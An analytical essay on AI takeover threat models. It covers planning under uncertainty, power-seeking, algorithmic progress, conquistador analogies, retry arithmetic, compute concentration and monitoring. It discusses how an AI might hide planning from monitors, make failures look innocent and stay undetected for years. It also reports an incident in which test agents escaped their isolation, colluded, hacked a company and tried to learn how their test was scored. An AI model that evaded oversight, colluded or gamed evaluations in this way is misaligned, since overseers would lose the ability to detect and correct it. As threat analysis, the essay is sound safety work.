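A planner that checks its results can ignore most of what might happen. Suppose each of 20 actions can turn out in three ways. A plan that covered every case would need 3²⁰ branches, or about 3.5 billion. A planner that acts, looks at the result and plans again makes at most 20 plans.

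FF-Replan won a 2004 contest for programs that plan under uncertainty, even though it ignored the uncertainty. It treated every action as if it had one certain result, and made a new plan whenever something else happened. Critics later showed that it did badly on problems where a wrong step couldn't be undone. A takeover attempt could easily include such steps, because people who discovered it might shut the AI down.

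Another way to avoid predicting the future is to do things that would help in most futures. Chess players bring out their pieces early without knowing which attack they'll make. Someone who doesn't know what she will need next year can save money. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, going left leads to one outcome and going right leads to a choice of three. If a planner's goal ranks the four outcomes at random, the best one is on the right three times out of four. The planner can go right first and work out later which outcome it wants.

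People who worry about a takeover often cite this result because it suggests that almost any goal could give an AI reasons to gather money, computers or influence. But the theorem is about ideal planners with goals drawn in a certain symmetrical way, and it doesn't show that real AIs will act this way. Gathering resources can also backfire when others are watching. A company that buys up its suppliers will provoke a reaction from its rivals and the competition authorities, even if it hasn't decided how to use them.

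### How fast the methods improve

Better methods also let AI developers get more out of the same hardware. Researchers usually measure this by how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls. Anson Ho collected the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and they ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. His best guess was 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50, though he said his guess might change from day to day.

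*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at 5× per year for one family of models, with a range of 2× to 10×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, about 60×. That figure is based on the least compute any later model needed to match an earlier one, and on a weighting of ability levels that the author chose by judgement.

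Even at a factor of 2 a year, the bottom of Ho's range, five years of progress would help training as much as having 32 times as many chips. Running a trained model has become cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given benchmark score by a factor of about 3 a year, after accounting for cheaper hardware and competition between companies. Any fixed estimate of the hardware an AI would need for a takeover would therefore soon be out of date.

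Some of the gains still depend on plenty of hardware, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. As Ho summarises the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. Ho also thinks that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Clever methods can therefore only partly replace computing power, because some work well only at scale and many need good data.

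Hotz, writing as geohot, doubted that anyone would find a trick that made computing 10²⁰ times more efficient, just as nobody has found one for steam engines. He expected new tricks to become harder to find. Even if progress didn't slow down, a gain of 10²⁰ would take 66 years if efficiency doubled every year, or 20 years if it grew tenfold every year, and rivals would probably copy most of the improvements. This is a good argument against a sudden, secret leap. But an AI would need such a large gain only if it had to outcompute everyone else, and programs have beaten people at poker with far less processing power than their opponents' brains.

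### No practice data for a takeover

Learned judgement is most reliable in situations like those in the training data, and Go programs have failed badly outside them. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The program learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones that KataGo failed to defend, and won more than 97% of its games. It still won about 72% when KataGo made 10 million searches per move. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then learned the trick and beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

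KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself, but hardly any of them can have contained such rings. An AI planning a takeover would have much less to learn from, because it could read about coups and frauds but not about any earlier takeover by an AI. However, Wang and colleagues could practise against KataGo as often as they liked, and people would need similar access to an AI to find its blind spots before it acted.

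An AI could practise parts of a takeover separately, such as persuading people or breaking into computers, but practising parts of a task doesn't always improve performance on the whole task. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a chess network only on puzzles, it became the best puzzle-solver in their study but much worse at playing full games. It lost roughly 260 rating points, so it would score about 18% against its earlier version.

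Errors also add up over long plans, which is why Barak and Edelman doubt that a system could learn such plans whole. A plan of 50 steps, each with a 90% chance of working, almost always fails. But if the planner notices each failure and can try each step up to three times, and the tries are independent, then each step fails only once in a thousand and the whole plan works 95% of the time. So the number of steps matters less than whether the planner can see its mistakes and repeat the step. A failed attempt to copy a file does little harm, but a failed attempt to bribe a general may end the plan and would make other generals harder to surprise.

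### Planning tests of language models

For several years, language models were bad at simple planning. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested them on problems about arranging toy blocks. Ordinary planning programs solve these problems in a fraction of a second, but in 2023 GPT-4 solved only about a third of them. It solved almost none when the researchers replaced words like "stack" with unrelated ones and left the problems otherwise the same, which suggests that the models relied on the familiar wording.

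Models that reason at length before answering did much better. In September 2024 the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones, but only 24% of a harder set that needed 20 to 40 steps. In late 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues tested GPT-5 on a wider range of planning problems, and it solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the words still lowered GPT-5's score, though by less than it had lowered the scores of earlier models.

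Researchers at Apple made a more pessimistic case in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with a few discs but failed completely as the number grew, even when given the method. Critics replied that writing out tens of thousands of moves would exceed the models' length limits, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The models could also write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs.

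Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. For each move, they asked a small model several times in separate calls and accepted an answer once it led every other answer by enough votes. This is good evidence that checking can stop errors from adding up. It shows little about planning, because the researchers supplied the method and divided the job into steps beforehand.

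Newer models have overcome most of the early failures on these tests, though they still lose some ability when the wording is unfamiliar. They have been slower to improve at some long contests. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported in April 2026 that, as far as its authors knew, no language model had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. A language model with access to a computer can run the chess engine Stockfish, but nobody has written a comparable program for politics.

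### What current agents can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and compares the results with the time skilled people need. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled people's working time, that it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

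METR says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, so a few successes or failures can change the estimate a lot. Its first range for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was 6 to 98 hours. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

The horizons are much shorter when the work has to be reliable. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. If the model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The lower figure suggests that the model fails at some fairly short tasks but completes some much longer ones. Retrying would help less than in the calculation with 50 steps, because a model that can't do a task will probably fail at it every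 time.

METR's tasks are also tidier than a takeover would be. Most have a clear goal and an automatic score, and nobody is trying to stop the agent. A 16-hour horizon in software doesn't mean a model can carry out a two-day plan involving people who are suspicious of it, and a takeover might take years.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had shared messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents pursued a shared aim without a full model of their surroundings. However, the attack was over in days, and its main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored, so it does not show that agents could keep up a plan for years against people who knew about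 it.

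## How good a plan would have to be, and how long it would take

An AI trying to take over would only need a plan that beat its opponents, who would face the same chaos and the same hard problems. People have sometimes taken power from far larger groups they knew very little about, and some of the most extreme cases are European conquests of the early 1500s.

### Three conquests

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described three of these conquests in a 2020 essay for AI Impacts. He thought people were wrong to assume that an AI could take over only if it was stronger than the rest of the world combined.

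Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He knew little about the empire beyond rumours. At first, he needed two interpreters to speak to Aztec envoys, one translating Spanish into Maya and the other Maya into Nahuatl. He recruited cities that resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage. In 1520 the city rose up and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, and captured the city.

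Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He seized the emperor at a supposedly peaceful meeting. The Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors, survived a rebellion by one of them, and fought a civil war among themselves. They did not control the whole region until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque completed his plan, which slightly overstates his success, because his attack on Aden, the port guarding the Red Sea, failed in 1513.

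Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with few resources, a modest lead in technology and cunning, and very little information. The conquerors weren't even united. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror doesn't have to beat all his rivals at once, because each victory brings allies for the next fight. Growing from 500 men to 100,000 takes fewer than eight doublings, so Cortés's army had to double about every three months.

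These cases are evidence against premise 3, that a planner needs a detailed world model. The conquerors learned what they needed as they went along and left much of the detail to other people. Commenters on the talk pointed out that the Spaniards governed through local elites and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, so they could collect taxes from a province without understanding how it worked.

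### What the historians object to

The historian Matthew Restall argues that accounts like these give the Spaniards too much credit. Cortés's local allies outnumbered his own men by hundreds to one, had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs, and often saw the result as their own victory. Spanish control also spread much more slowly than the legend suggests, and the last independent Maya city held out until 1697.

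Restall also says the conquerors' methods were routine. They found a local ally and an interpreter, made a show of violence and seized the ruler, as Spanish and Portuguese expeditions had been doing for about a century. This helps explain how they managed without a good model of Aztec society, but it weakens the comparison with AI, because nobody has a tested routine for taking over the modern world. Kokotajlo agrees that experience was probably the conquerors' main advantage in strategy, and suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same benefit. We can't use the three conquests to test that suggestion, because there is no reason to think the conquerors were more intelligent than the people they fought.

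The most common objection is that disease explains the conquests. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had fled the city, that it killed his allies too, and that plague played no part in Albuquerque's success. This reply is fairly convincing for Mexico, although Restall counts disease among the main causes of the conquest. It is less convincing for Peru, where an epidemic had apparently killed the previous emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war, so Pizarro's success is better evidence about societies in crisis than about stable ones.

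There were also failures. Asked about them after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, later took about 300 men into Florida, and four survived. According to *Empires of the Weak* in the Asian Review of Books, Portugal and the Habsburgs committed many men and much money to North Africa but gained very little, and Portugal lost Mombasa to the Omanis in 1698. But most of the lost American expeditions never found an empire to conquer, so they don't show that attempts to conquer one usually failed.

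Sharman (2019) goes further in *Empires of the weak*, arguing that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late 1700s, and that they controlled the sea largely because the big Asian states cared about land and didn't contest the sea. On land, according to the New York Journal of Books review, Europeans relied on local allies and deferred to empires they had little chance of beating. If Sharman is right, Albuquerque did well partly because he wanted something his strongest potential opponents didn't value much. An AI might have a similar opening if it gathered things that nobody was guarding, but it would lose this advantage once governments took the threat seriously.

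The biggest difference between the conquerors and an AI is that the conquerors had a safe home. The Aztecs couldn't attack Spain, which could keep sending ships even after repeated disasters. An AI's computers would mostly be in countries it was trying to take over, and their governments could cut off the power.

### How much retries help

Retries, which rescued the 50-step plan in the earlier example, also reduce how accurate a planner has to be. Suppose a plan has ten stages and each attempt at a stage has a 50% chance of working. With one attempt per stage, the whole plan succeeds about 0.1% of the time. With three independent tries per stage, it succeeds about 26% of the time. For n stages, k tries per stage and a chance p that each try works:

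chance of success = (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ

The same formula gives the accuracy a planner would need for an even chance of completing all ten stages.

| Tries per stage | Plan's chance if each try works half the time | How often each try must work for an even chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 93% |
| 2 | 6% | 74% |
| 3 | 26% | 59% |
| 5 | 73% | 42% |
| 10 | 99% | 24% |

A planner that gets ten tries at each stage can be wrong on three tries out of four and still have about an even chance of completing the plan. The conquerors Cortés and Albuquerque also had second tries, and both succeeded against opponents who knew what the two men wanted. Cortés lost Tenochtitlan and took it the next year. Albuquerque captured Goa early in 1510, lost it within months and recaptured it in November.

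But in practice, repeated tries often aren't independent. If "50%" means the planner doesn't know whether its method works at all, the plan's chance of success stays at 0.1% unless the planner switches to another method.

Failures can also alert people to the plan. Suppose each failed try has a one-in-five chance of exposing the plan, and the plan ends if it is exposed. Three tries per stage then give it an 8% chance of success instead of 26%, and even unlimited tries give it only 16%. If half of all failures expose the plan, three tries per stage give it 1.5%. So an AI might gain more from making its failures look innocent than from making better forecasts.

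Repeated attempts can also work against the defenders, even if each one is unlikely to succeed. The computational physicist who examined Yudkowsky's takeover plan thought that no workable plan could guarantee success, but that one with about a 0.01% chance might exist. At those odds, about 6,900 independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. At 1% per attempt, 69 would be enough. The defenders would have to stop every attempt, although they would presumably get better at it after the first few.

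### Whether spreading compute around would protect people

Hotz thought no AI would dominate, mainly because no system would have most of the world's compute. Writing as geohot, he expected ownership of compute to follow a power law, with a few large owners and many small ones. He said the thing to prevent was a "51% attack on compute". He opposed legal caps on the size of training runs because a single group that broke the cap while everyone else obeyed it could end up dominant.

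One owner can have a majority even if ownership follows a power law. Suppose there are 100 owners, and the second largest has half as much as the largest, the third largest a third as much, and so on. The largest then has 19% of the total. But if the second largest has a quarter as much and the third largest a ninth, which is also a power law, the largest has 61%.

Actual ownership looks more like the first case than the second. Colossus 2 has only about 5% of the computing power of all AI chips sold through 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Its share of today's total must be smaller, because companies kept buying chips in 2026. But some companies own many sites, so ownership is more concentrated by company than by site.

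The comparison with a 51% attack is also misleading. The phrase comes from Bitcoin, whose users treat the record of payments with the most computation behind it as the true one. An attacker with 30% of the computing power who starts six steps behind has only a 0.6% chance of ever catching up, while one with more than half is certain to catch up eventually. Half is a threshold in Bitcoin only because of that rule. Politics and war have no such rule, and Pluribus showed that poker doesn't either.

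Owning the hardware also doesn't guarantee control over the AI running on it. One developer's model can run on hardware that belongs to hundreds of companies. If its copies had the same aims, could coordinate and could stop their owners from changing them, it would make sense to count them as one actor. But agents from the same developer don't always act together. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, about 40% of OpenAI's agents didn't join in.

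Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to collude. According to Kraus's (2025) summary in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they think people wouldn't know how to steer any of these AIs well enough to keep them on humanity's side, so the AIs could make deals that left people out. Kraus answers that preventing widespread collusion might not require perfect control. That seems right if the AIs differ. But if one copy of a model is used to guard another, both may have the same flaw.

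Defenders also have to use their share of compute for defense. Suppose they own 95% of the world's compute, but use nearly all of it to answer customers' questions and only 1% of it to look for rogue AIs. An AI using 2% of the world's compute for an attack would then be using about twice as much as the defenders were using to stop it. The defenders could redirect the rest, but only after they had noticed the attack and agreed what to do. Hotz's argument therefore depends on early warning as much as on who owns the chips.

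### Delays that faster thinking doesn't remove

Suppose a project takes people 100 weeks, with 60 weeks of thinking and 40 of waiting for test results, deliveries and replies. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster still needs just over 40 weeks, so it finishes only 2.5 times as fast. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel processors in 1967. If w is the share of the time spent waiting and s is how much faster the machine thinks:

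overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

With w = 0.4, the speed-up can never exceed 2.5, however large s is.

Experiments are one reason a plan would take time. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he thinks organisms, wars and elections are too complex for anyone to fully understand, so even a very intelligent planner would have to keep testing its ideas in the real world. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution and say that nobody, however clever, can predict what such a process will produce, yet they also guess that a superintelligence could learn to design living things in under a week.

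The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because a designer can choose the designs it understands best, while someone predicting evolution has to work with whatever evolves. But Lee's point about testing still holds.

In a Lawfare review, Kraus describes several replies from Yudkowsky and Soares. They say a superintelligence would use computer simulations, get more out of existing data, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. They also say it would overengineer its technology to work despite any remaining uncertainty. Kraus accepts that these methods could save a lot of time, but doubts that they would make radical inventions easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

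Overengineering is a good reply to premise 3. A civil engineer who can't predict the exact load on a bridge makes it several times stronger than the expected load requires. An AI could similarly prepare three ways to get something when it needed only one of them to work. It could also run experiments side by side. Ten four-week tests take 40 weeks one after another, but four weeks if they all run at once. All of this needs more equipment, money and people, though, which makes the plan harder to hide. Tests that run at the same time also can't build on each other's results.

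The need for local knowledge can also delay a plan. The physicist imagined an AI that has chatted with an employee for a week and gets one guess at his password, which is the name of his first cat. A stranger named the cat 20 years ago, so the AI can't work out the name by thinking more about the conversation. It could ask him or look for an old photo caption online, but that would be gathering information, not calculating. Asking takes little computing, but it risks making him wonder why the AI wants to know.

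*AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that organisations rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, and that societies limit experiments on people because of the harm they can do. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous, whereas AlphaZero learned chess in hours. An AI that didn't care about harm could ignore some of these limits, but it would still have to wait for the results of its experiments, and people might notice what it was doing to them.

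Building things is also slow, because factories need sites, machinery and power. A reader of Understanding AI asked whether a superintelligence could manage with the existing electricity supply, or would have to spend a decade getting planning permission for another 100 gigawatts. Even an AI that ignored planning law would need people or robots to do the construction.

### Hiding the work

The physicist also argued that a secret plan has to take little computing power. If one model uses half its computing power on secret calculations and a rival model doesn't, the first will be slower at its real job, and its owners will delete it. They may also investigate why it was slow and discover the plot.

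This is a strong argument against secret simulations on a huge scale, but an AI that needed only rough reasoning to plan might still go unnoticed. By the earlier estimate, a site like Colossus 2 could run about 78 million copies of a mid-sized model. If 1,000 of those copies did nothing but plan a takeover, they would use about 0.001% of the site's capacity, which is too little to notice on a power bill.

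Monitoring what the models write could work better than monitoring how much power they use. Kraus suggests having cheap, fast language models continuously check an advanced AI's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. That would make long secret planning much harder, provided the monitors can recognise it. An AI could also do some of its planning during legitimate work. For example, an assistant that drafts a company's security policy has good reasons to think about how someone might break in.

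Having to run experiments makes it harder for an AI to hide. The physicist pointed out that an AI that couldn't calculate everything in advance might have to rent premises, hire staff, invent a cover story and ship materials between laboratories. He thought humans would have a large advantage if such a test exposed the AI, because people can survive without electricity and an AI can't. Losing electricity would be extremely painful for people, though, and governments might hesitate to shut down their own power grids on uncertain evidence.

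### Intelligence and power

Lee also objects that intelligence is different from power. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill stayed in charge because the scientists' ideas were useless without a state to enrich the uranium and intercept the messages.

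The example shows that being clever doesn't automatically bring power. It is weaker evidence about what happens when someone clever tries to seize power, since these scientists were on the same side as their governments and, as far as anyone knows, never tried. Cortés did try, and he began with much less than the Aztecs had. But he had armed men who obeyed him, whereas an AI would first have to get people or machines to act for it.

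Lee also thinks chess misleads people about AI, because both players start with equal forces, whereas an AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies have. A person playing against a chess program could also run a copy of it and play its moves, which would win about half the time. He therefore thinks the useful question is whether the best AI would be much smarter than people advised by the second-best one. He expects rival companies to be only a few months behind whoever builds the first superhuman AI.

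How much advice helps depends on whether the advisers are honest and whether people act on the advice in time. A chess player can copy a program's move in seconds, but a government may have to pass a law before it can follow good advice.

An AI's takeover plan would not have to be as good if the defenders were careless. Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers' control and takes over the world. Kraus complains that Sable's makers do no real safety testing, that the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and that nobody suspects an AI even during a terrible plague. He points out that each obstacle Sable gets past is also a place where people could stop a real AI, for instance by protecting its weights better.

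### When people hand over the power

An AI wouldn't have to work out how to seize resources that people had already given it. If it ran a ministry's payments, a port's cranes and an army's drones, much of the work of a takeover would be done before it started planning one. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, but the advisers end up effectively in charge, using the humans who obey them to suppress those who don't.

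Competition could push people to let AIs make decisions that nobody checks. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 purchasing decisions a day and its human supervisor has time to check only 100, or 1%. Her company could slow the AI down until she could check them all, but it would lose business to a rival that didn't. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that whole societies could lose control in a similar way. In their view, companies and states serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AIs did the work, companies and states would have less reason to serve people, even if no AI had planned this.

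*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that any such shift will be slow. It argues that factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations often still use statistical methods that are decades old. The essay also predicts that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI.

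Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems, but it doesn't ensure that they keep the ability to go back. An organisation could test this by checking whether it can switch its AI off for a month and keep working. If the staff who knew how to do the job have left, its legal right to switch off the AI would be hard to use. Adoption is also uneven, and an AI wouldn't need to control every hospital and school if it controlled the systems that everyone else depended on.

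### Days or years

If an AI tried to take over within days, it would have to use the computers, weapons and institutions that already existed. It couldn't build factories or win many people's trust in that time. It would also have few chances to retry, so each stage would have to be almost certain to work. Its main advantage would be that the takeover might be over before governments agreed on what was happening. A fast takeover is therefore most plausible if the AI has prepared for a long time or people have already given it a great deal of control.

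Over years, an AI could make mistakes, learn from them and gain allies, as the conquerors did. But it would have to stay hidden or tolerated throughout. With a 2% chance of exposure each month, it would have about a 30% chance of remaining undetected for five years. Its owners would probably also replace it with a newer model, which might not share its aims, and rival AIs would catch up. An early lead would matter only if the AI turned it into something lasting, such as control of institutions that people couldn't easily do without.

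A plan can also combine the two, as many military coups do. The plotters spend months quietly recruiting officers, then act openly, usually for a day or two, with troops and weapons that the state has already paid for. An AI that worked this way would need secrecy and patience while it prepared, and it could finish most of its computing before the fast part began.
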